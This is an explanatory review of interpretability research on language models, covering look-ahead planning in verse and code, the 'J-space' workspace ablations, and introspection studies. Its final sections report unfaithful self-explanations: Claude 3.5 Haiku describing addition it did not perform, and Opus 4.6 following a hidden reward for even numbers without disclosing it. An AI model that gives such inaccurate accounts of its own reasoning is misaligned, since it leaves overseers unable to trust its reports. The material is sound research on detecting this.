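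| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing the earlier text, so most of what a small model passes forward seems to be breadcrumbs. In a further experiment on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between myopic and ordinary models grew with size, although the myopic training began only after ordinary pretraining.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the by-product reading in Gemma 2, a more recent model. The researchers trained linear maps to predict up to five tokens further ahead. These maps relied more on features that served the immediate prediction than on pre-cached features.

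This is good evidence against treating every trace of a later word as preparation, but it is weaker evidence against planning than it may seem. A model can pre-cache without planning, for example by storing the fact that "keys" is plural for a later verb it hasn't chosen yet. And a representation of "rabbit" at a line break can help the model predict the very next words of the line, in which case even myopic training would reward it.

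The most ambitious claims about look-ahead rest on probes alone. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded the activations of models with up to 72 billion parameters after they had read a prompt but before they had answered. Small neural networks trained on these activations could predict six properties of the whole response better than chance:

- its length
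- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that would appear in a story
- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasons
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether it would take the right side on a factual claim

The probes also worked on prompts from different datasets, though less accurately. Dong and colleagues call this planning, but many of the properties the probes predict depend heavily on the question. In one of their multiple-choice prompts, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include "populated areas". A model could work out the answer while reading the prompt and then explain it, without choosing any word of the explanation to lead up to it. Similarly, a probe may predict a long response because it has detected a question that calls for one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the representations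 influence what the model writes.

They also tried the probes at intervals during a response. For the choice of animal and for whether an answer would be correct, the probes' accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They interpret this as an initial outline followed by more local writing. The pattern would also fit a model that gets a general impression from the prompt and settles the details when it reaches them.

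### Repeating the test in open models

The same carrot prompt produced a different result in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for features that promote a later word and then suppressed them at an earlier position. They counted a case as planning only if the suppression changed the next token, changed at least one token in between and removed the later word.

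Gemma continued the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of Gemma's features passed the test. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. Others responded to sounds or to the idea of compulsion, as in "had to grab". Both models found a rhyme for "grab it", so a good rhyme alone can't show that a model planned.

Nainani and colleagues then applied the test to 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. In one planned case, the program had to sort pairs by their second item, which Python writes as "x[1]". Features that promote "1" were already active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never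 wrote "1", and failed the task.

Some of their cases are less convincing than others. In a task on tetrahedral numbers, suppressing features for "2" made the model abandon the correct formula, which contains "(n+2)". But the earliest of these features was in the first layer, at the word "find". If that word came from an instruction like "find the n-th tetrahedral number", the model had not yet read what to find, so that feature can't have been a plan for this formula.

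Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On sentences like the one about financial records, the two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Features for words like "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected mistakes. The researchers then repeated the test with all other features held fixed, to check whether the "accountant" features raise the score of "an" directly because the two words occur together. The effect was much weaker, which suggests that the "accountant" features normally act through separate features for choosing the article.

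They found similar features in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should write "is" because the word after it will be "1". Smaller models could do the subtraction and still produce "there are 1 dog". The use of these features counts as planning by both tests, but the planned word is only one place beyond the next token.

To test longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. They then suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and activated those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so they carry the sound forward into the second line.

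To test whether the rest of the line prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from each line written under steering and from each original line. They then had the model finish both, still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered lines had not led up to it any better than the originals. The models mostly wrote the second line with little planning, detected that it was about to end, and then used the first line to get the rhyming sound.

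The largest model showed something closer to planning, but only in a small minority of couplets. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in the middle of children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word in. Larger models did this more often, but it also depended on how strongly the researchers activated the features.

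### Whether the line break matters

In Haiku, the plan was at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for a plan there in 14 open models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Linear probes at the line break predicted the rhyme in many of them, and more accurately in larger models. To test for a causal effect, they took pairs of first lines that ended in different sounds, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". They copied the activations at one position from one line to the other and counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the line the activations came from.

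| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The figures are for copying all layers at once. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The others relied on the rhyme word itself, although the probes had also found rhyme information at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models. In those models, the information at the line break is only correlated with the rhyme. According to Ma and Rui, *What's the plan?* (2026) had used steering to reach a similar conclusion, finding that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters keep the relevant information at the last word of the line.

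In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which move information about the rhyme word to the line break around layers 28 to 30. Copying only what those heads carried produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when everything at the best single layer was replaced. This account is unusually specific, but it comes from only five pairs of lines. They also measured only the rhyme at the end, so they haven't shown that the model changes the middle of the line to prepare for it.

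*Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) tried to reproduce Haiku's planning site using open models and publicly available cross-layer transcoders. Some tests can be criticized for stopping the prompt just before the rhyme word, which leaves the model nothing to plan. The researchers therefore stopped the prompt at the line break and made the model compose the whole last line. Steering at the line break changed the first word of that line but never redirected the rhyme. In all 36 runs, steering had its largest effect at a position inside the new line, next to the rhyme.

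The study also found a flaw in the scoring that could make planning look more common than it is. If steering towards "around" makes a line begin with "around", and the line happens to end in "found", a simple count includes it as a successful change of rhyme.

These results make it unsafe to generalise from Haiku to all language models. They don't refute the experiment on Haiku, because a different model may use a different method and the open transcoders may have missed features that Anthropic's transcoders found. Gemma-3-27B is the only open model in these studies where changing the line break clearly changes the rhyme.

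### How far ahead

Even where the causal evidence is good, models may only have learned a habit for verse. Couplets are common in training data, and the line break is a convenient place to store a rhyme because it comes at a predictable point. The experiments with "an accountant", "is 1" and the sorting program are a partial answer, since none of them involves verse. But they don't point to a general ability to plan, and the mechanism that chooses "an" is different from the one that handles rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time, where planning reduces the training loss enough to be worth the capacity.

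The clearest demonstrations of both forward and backward planning cover distances from two tokens to one short line of verse. In ordinary text, even passive traces fade quickly. Ma and Rui trained probes on continuations of passages from a large general collection, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. The distance also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on text generated from a formal grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, whereas models trained to find paths encoded much more about later steps. Its measure is a statistical association between internal states and later output, so it has the same limitation as a probe.

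*ParaScopes* (2025) is one of the few attempts to study planning across a whole paragraph. It tries to reconstruct the paragraph a model is about to write from the residual stream at the preceding paragraph break. The method often recovers the general topic and sometimes more specific details. *ParaScopes* compares this information to seeing the next five to ten tokens, which would usually reveal a paragraph's subject but not its argument. The information changes sharply at the break, so the model seems to form or revise it there instead of carrying a detailed outline from much earlier. Decoding a topic also doesn't show that the model chooses its sentences to reach a particular end.

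None of these studies shows a model choosing an essay's conclusion in advance and writing towards it. The models they tested are also smaller or older than today's leading ones, and several of the effects were stronger in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that later training may matter as well. During pretraining, a model always sees the correct earlier words, even where it would have made a mistake, so its poor planning never affects the text it has to continue. Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it has written itself, where writing "a" instead of "an" makes it harder to use "accountant" next.

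A model that writes out its reasoning can also outline an essay before starting it, and then needs to hold much less of the plan in its activations. A reader can see the outline, but to know how much the model relied on it, they would have to change it and check what happens to the essay.

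## Fluent text without the states a model can report

At a line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations already contained "rabbit", a word it could have written but hadn't yet. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for states of this kind in newer Claude models. When they removed the most active ones, the model still wrote fluent sentences but mostly lost the ability to reason through several steps without writing them down.

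The idea came from *global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes, such as vision and movement, in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can access. The rest remains unavailable for either, which is why people can walk without being able to report how they keep their balance.

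### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer encodes words the same way the last layer does. The *Jacobian lens* replaces that assumption with a measurement.

The researchers take the residual stream at one layer and position. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in it would change the numbers at the end of the network, at that position and at every later one. The result is a table of rates of change, known as a Jacobian. If raising the tenth number by 0.01 raises the third number at the end by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. The researchers then average these tables over the positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

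J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over passages, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

To read a particular state, they use the averaged table in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Multiplying the list *h_ℓ* by *J_ℓ* estimates the effect such a list typically has at the end of the network. The model's final rescaling and matrix *W_U* then turn this estimate into a score for every token. If *J_ℓ* left every list unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens.

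The averaging separates what a state makes the model likely to say in general from its effect in one text. Suppose a direction makes "8" more likely in a question about a spider's legs, and "silk" more likely in a passage about thread. In hundreds of other texts it affects neither word, but it often makes "spider" more likely later in the text. The average keeps the effect on "spider" and dilutes the other two.

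On one prompt whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but in earlier layers it showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token. The researchers don't regard this as a fault, because they wanted to find intermediate steps rather than the output.

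The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more of these directions than numbers in the residual stream, so a combination of enough of them could reproduce any state. The *J-space* therefore includes only states that can be reproduced by adding together positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. Most states match such a combination only partly. The researchers call the closest match the state's J-space component, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The lens gave meaningful results from a little over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

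### Five properties of the J-space

The researchers designed the lens to find states that a model can report. They then tested, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the same states had other properties that people associate with conscious thought. Their main method was to measure how much of two directions a state contained, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

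To test *verbal report*, the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer", but after they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 88% of trials. The researchers also found a direction for each concept without the lens, by recording activations just before the model answered a request to "Tell me about" it. Only 6 to 7% of the variance of these directions lay in the J-space, but swapping that part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size.

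*Directed modulation* means that instructions can change what the J-space contains. When the researchers told Sonnet to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Across similar trials, the answer ranked in the lens's top five at some point in 95% of responses. This fell to 72% when the model also had to concentrate on something else, such as citrus fruits. The evidence of control is weaker than it may seem, because mentioning a target in the prompt was usually enough to put it in the J-space, and telling the model to focus on it added only a little.

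To test *internal reasoning*, the researchers used prompts with an unspoken middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping the model's internal "spider" direction for its "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts, the answer that matched the swap became the most probable in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, so the "ant" direction probably did not just encode the answer "6".

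A similar swap gives another example of backward planning. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the model's next line, which ended in "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" at every position, the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

*Flexible generalization* requires different computations to use the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But only 76 of 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words worked, and doubling the strength raised that to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked and none of the 48 number swaps did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

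*Selectivity* means that some tasks don't depend on the J-space even when they need the same information as tasks that do. The researchers gave Sonnet a Spanish passage with a question and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space at the question's tokens. The model then said that the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Results were similar for all eight passages tested. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task, so finding a concept in the J-space doesn't prove that the model is using it.

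Researchers found a similar result for the character count that models use to place line breaks. Numbers didn't appear in the J-space while the model continued a passage with lines of fixed width. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement didn't change where the model broke the line.

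### Removing the J-space

To ablate the most active contents of the J-space, the researchers found the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, over a band of middle layers, and deleted the part of the residual stream along each. They spared any direction whose token was among the ten most probable next tokens in a normal run. Otherwise the model might have failed only because it could no longer produce the word it was about to write. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

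Heavy ablation cut Sonnet's accuracy from near-perfect to near zero on the prompts with an unspoken middle step. On ordinary documents, it changed next-token predictions much less at most positions. Where it did change them, the model still wrote fluently but missed something it would have had to infer from the context. In one passage, the normal prediction depended on the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and the model without its J-space gave a more generic continuation.

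The researchers then tested fourteen tasks:

| Tasks | Sonnet 4.5 with its J-space removed |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable | At or near its normal score, even under heavy ablation |
| Reasoning with an unspoken step, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets, trivia questions | Well below the normal score of Haiku 4.5 |
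| School mathematics, with and without written working | Held up much better with written working |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The claim about facts is too broad. A multiple-choice exam tests many facts, but it includes the right answer among the options. Trivia questions require the model to produce the answer, and on these its score fell below a smaller model's.

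The claim about fluency also has limits, since the model wrote much worse summaries and sonnets. The best evidence about longer prose comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers removed the ten most active directions from only the first third of the J-space's working layers. Sonnet could still write short stories, and another model, Opus 4.6, rated them only slightly worse than normal ones. When asked to describe how someone feels while waiting by the phone for news they are dreading, Sonnet wrote a detailed and coherent answer that read more like a log of events. Its descriptions of its own experience became flatter in the same way. Removing more directions, or directions in later layers, tended to make the responses incoherent.

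Deleting ten strongly active directions disturbs the model a lot whatever they represent, so a control has to disturb it by the same amount. The researchers ran such controls for the descriptions of experience, and equally large changes along other directions left the language close to normal. For the fourteen tasks, the published comparison is with an intact Haiku 4.5. That comparison shows that the losses were large, but not that removing an equal amount of other content would have done less harm.

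In a better-controlled experiment, the researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads in these layers that most selectively copy J-space content from one position to another. This changed the model's most probable next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they disabled randomly chosen heads in the same layers. But the share of trials in which the model could name a concept the researchers had inserted into its activations fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the random heads caused no such fall. The experiment separates ordinary text prediction from the ability to report an internal state, although it doesn't test reasoning.

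### Other explanations

Taken at face value, the ablation shows that fluent writing and flexible reasoning depend on partly different states within one model. This resembles the distinction between formal competence, which is command of a language's rules, and functional competence, which is the ability to use the language to reason. But several other explanations could account for at least some of the results.

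The ablation removes only part of the J-space. About 25 directions are typically active at once, and the researchers removed ten. The lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it shows "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot". The model may therefore have passed the exam questions partly by using content that the ablation missed. That content was not enough for the prompts with an unspoken step.

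The ablation may also remove too much. J-lens directions can overlap with directions the model uses for other purposes, so deleting everything along the "France" direction could damage an unrelated representation.

A damaged model might fail at harder tasks first, but the exam questions are evidence against this because they aren't easy. The format of the tasks may explain some of the difference. In all five tasks the model could still do, it could choose from a few options or take its answer from the text in front of it, whereas the tasks where its performance fell most required it to produce something new. The mathematics tests used the same problems in two formats, but written working also divides a hard problem into easier steps, so those results fit either explanation.

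The results on the Spanish passages are much harder to explain by difficulty. General damage might stop a model from naming García Márquez, but it wouldn't make the model name a famous French author instead. The researchers made the swap only at the question, so the model could still have taken the language from the passage when it continued in Spanish. But the passage was just as available when the model was asked to name the language, and it answered "French".

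Another experiment used sentences that imply something without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model was told to name either the country described or a different one. When the researchers removed the "France" direction from the earlier J-space layers, the model could still name France almost as well, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often. Removing the direction for another country had a much smaller effect. Removing the "France" direction from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, which is unsurprising because those layers prepare the output. Across 63 such items, the earlier layers seem to have held information that the model needed to avoid an answer but not to give it. However, avoiding the obvious answer is probably harder than giving it, so this experiment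 doesn't rule out difficulty as an explanation as completely as the Spanish one does.

### The commentaries and a replication

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their views as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed a version of global workspace theory based on neurons with long-range connections, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They are particularly interested that the J-space emerged in training without anyone designing it.

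They also describe several differences from the brain. Brain activity can circulate through the same neurons for as long as a thought lasts, but a forward pass goes through each layer only once. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, while the J-space shares its units with everything else in the model. The J-space can hold about 25 concepts, compared with the three or four items that people can usually keep in working memory, but many of the 25 are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

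Dehaene and Naccache proposed further tests, including the one about avoiding an implied answer. In another, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. These suggestions came out of several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the paper was still changing, which probably improved the paper but makes the commentary less independent.

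Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious about the word "workspace". They think the paper gives strong evidence that some representations are especially available for report and reasoning. They are less convinced that these representations form a single system with shared mechanisms, and they note that the paper puts little emphasis on the separate specialised modules that global workspace theory describes. They also suggest that J-space directions may have unusually wide influence inside the model partly because the lens selects directions that have large effects on later output.

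The ablation result depends only on the first of these claims. Even if the representations that the lens finds had no common mechanism, removing them would still harm silent reasoning much more than ordinary text prediction.

The commentators disagree about what the J-space implies for consciousness. Anthropic says its experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences. Butlin and colleagues consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that mechanistic interpretability has found in language models, but remain very uncertain whether these models feel anything. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of subjective experience to dissolve once scientists can explain in enough detail how conscious information is processed.

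According to Anthropic, the third commentary, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings in an open-weight model. Anthropic has released its code, and Neuronpedia hosts the lens for several open models, so other researchers can try the ablation. A partial replication in one model can't show how common the separation between fluency and reasoning is. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also don't know how the J-space changes with a model's size, and they report the fourteen-task ablation only for Sonnet 4.5. When they removed J-space directions from Haiku 4.5 while it described its experience, its writing became incoherent before its style changed in any other way, so fluency and reasoning may be harder to separate in smaller models.

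## Whether a model can explain its own writing

A person needs hours to trace how a model chose one word, even when the prompt is short. Asking the model would be much easier, and chatbots readily answer questions about why they wrote something. To check whether such an answer is true, researchers have to compare it with what happened inside the model, as they have done for one simple addition problem.

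### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their attribution graph contains two parallel paths. One approximates the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leading to a feature for sums that end in 5. The model needs both paths to reach 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

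The last-digit feature turned up in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a list of academic references, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which means adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

They then asked Haiku for the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for the one-word answer contained the same groups of features as before. The explanation is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9, but it leaves out the estimate near 92 and describes an exact sum of the tens that the researchers didn't find.

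Training makes this kind of explanation likely. A model learns to explain addition by predicting explanations that people wrote, but it learns to add through whatever parameter changes make the right number more probable. If a training document uses the school method for a sum, the loss falls when the model gives "carried the 1" a high probability, however the model itself adds. Human ratings probably don't correct this, because a rater sees a clear and valid method and can't tell that the model used another.

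But true explanations are possible. When Haiku explains its sum, its attention heads can still read from the positions where it computed the answer. Some models may have learned to use that information when they describe themselves.

### Predicting its own choices

A model's account of its writing is worth more than an outsider's guess only if the model draws on information about itself that the outsider lacks. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for it with pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not. They calculated which sentence a model was more likely to write:

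direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which was the better English sentence and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers:

stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

To cancel out any habit of answering "1", they asked the question with the sentences in both orders.

A model's stated and direct preferences could agree just because the model is good at English. The researchers therefore checked whether a model's stated preferences predicted its own direct preferences better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from different random starting values. They found no advantage across 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Most models were accurate by both methods. But on the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to make the test informative, the correlation between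 stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A similar test on predicting the next word gave the same result, including on random strings of words that have no right continuation.

Asking a model about a sentence therefore shows how the model judges it, which may not match what the model would write. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other models, such as larger closed ones, might do better.

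An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), was more positive. Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as an answer's second character. The models predicted their own answers better than other models did after training on the same facts about them. Song and colleagues object that the models being compared may have differed in many other ways.

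In *Looking Inward*, models couldn't beat a simple guess when predicting some properties of their own answers, and these properties tended to involve long answers. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its answer within a forward pass and then describe the result, which wouldn't work for a long response. A model that can predict its answer this way doesn't necessarily know what would cause that answer.

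### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested a Claude model's self-reports by putting a known state into the model. He first obtained its pattern of activations for a concept such as "bread", using "Tell me about" requests as in the J-space experiments. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added the pattern to its residual stream on some trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

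At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The public versions of the Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection, although some versions trained to avoid refusals made many. When Opus 4.1 succeeded, it reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

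The injection might have made the model more likely to say "yes" only because that answer leads on to talking about bread. Lindsey tested this by telling the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which let it mention bread either way. It still detected the injection in 9 of 50 trials. Most people who ask a chatbot about its writing don't explain what it should look for or hint that anything is unusual. When Lindsey left out the explanation of injections and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

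Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and a Llama model with 405 billion. At the best layer, the Qwen model reported an injection in 54% of its coherent responses, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Three quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one.

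They conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it is. The correct guesses may come from the injection itself, which makes the model more likely to write the injected word. A general tendency to say yes also explains part of the detection result, but not all of it. Under one strong injection, the Qwen model claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, but it reported an injected thought more often than that under the same conditions.

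Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They describe late features that make the model answer "no" by default, and earlier features that respond to many kinds of injection and suppress the late ones. The model uses largely different components to name the concept. Lindsey is a co-author, so the work isn't independent of his experiments.

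They also tested copies of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at different stages of training, to find out when the ability appears. After pretraining, and again after training to imitate good responses, the model claimed injections that hadn't happened and couldn't tell them from real ones. It could do so only after training on pairs of better and worse responses, which didn't have to come from any particular subject. This fits the account of Haiku's arithmetic, because imitation alone did not produce reports that depended on the model's own state.

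Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection at a moderate strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse. A model's denial may therefore be as poor a guide to its internal state as a confident explanation.

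In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the models in Lindsey's trials detect. A model's state was unusual in those trials exactly when someone had altered its activations, so a model could answer correctly by detecting only that its state was unusual. The researchers added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to tell the effects of a prompt from those of an injection.

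This is a strong objection to the idea that the models monitor their activations as such, though the researchers couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used. The models do still detect something about their state. Singh and colleagues compare this to a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold. Such a program could reliably report a change, but it couldn't explain why a story ended the way it did.

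### Written-out reasoning

Haiku explained its sum after it had answered. When a model instead writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning can help produce the answer. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model explains its answers accurately by planting an influence. They ask a set of questions twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a note saying that a professor favours option B. In a made-up example, the hint changes 40 answers to B and the model's reasoning mentions the note in 12 of those cases, so the model discloses the influence 30% of the time. In the other 28 cases, the reasoning may look sound and still omit something that decided the answer. Researchers should repeat each question because some answers would change by chance, even without the hint.

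In another test, the researcher changes the reasoning instead, by inserting an error or cutting the text short, and then lets the model finish. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that part of the text, although the model may also have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied the planted-influence test to Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, and it always gave one. After they added a system prompt with a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on small details of the prompt and apparently didn't occur in the public version of the service.

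They also describe a case where the model's answer didn't follow from its written reasoning. Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out, correctly, that the answer to a problem was 24 and then wrote 48. Before they investigated, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised problems with incorrect answers during training.

A disclosure rate depends heavily on which hints the researcher chooses, so no single figure can describe how faithful a model is. The test also covers only influences that researchers planted. To find others, they need to look in the activations for content that the model doesn't write down.

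### Translating activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed the *natural language autoencoder* for this purpose. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses activations and rebuilds them, but the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of text.

It consists of two further language models, which start as copies of the one under study. The *verbalizer* receives a list of activations, *h*, in place of a token's embedding and writes a description, *z*. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to recover the original list. Training reduces the average squared error:

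loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

share of variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here *h̄* is the average of all the activations, so always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Because the verbalizer samples words, the researchers train it by reinforcement learning, which favours descriptions that help the reconstructor rebuild the activation.

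The loss does not require the text to make sense to people, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read a passage. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The readable style thus comes partly from another model's guesses about what goes on inside a model, which the researchers say introduces unknown biases.

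They checked the descriptions in several ways:

- They used activations that should contain known information, such as the user's occupation, and tested whether it appeared in the description. Scores improved during training, sometimes only slightly. One rose from 83% to 86%.
- They paraphrased descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French. The reconstruction got only a little worse, so the verbalizer was probably not hiding a code in its wording.
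- They edited a description, reconstructed both versions and steered the model along the difference. On the couplet about the carrot, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" could make Opus 4.6 end its line with "a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time.

The edited couplet could have worked simply because the text contained "mouse". An experiment on the odd numbers avoids this problem. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the system prompt, and Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. Steering in a random direction had less effect.

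The method has also produced findings that others could check without relying on it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had inferred the user's native language from faint cues. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

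Even so, the descriptions often make false claims about the text, and further training hardly changed this. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The loss can stay low despite such errors, since the wrong chronicle's name still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. In line with this, deleting a false but related claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true.

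A reader can check claims about a passage against the passage, but can't check claims about what the model is considering this way, and those may be wrong just as often. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activations don't contain. With a score of 0.6 to 0.8, a description also misses 20 to 40% of the variance.

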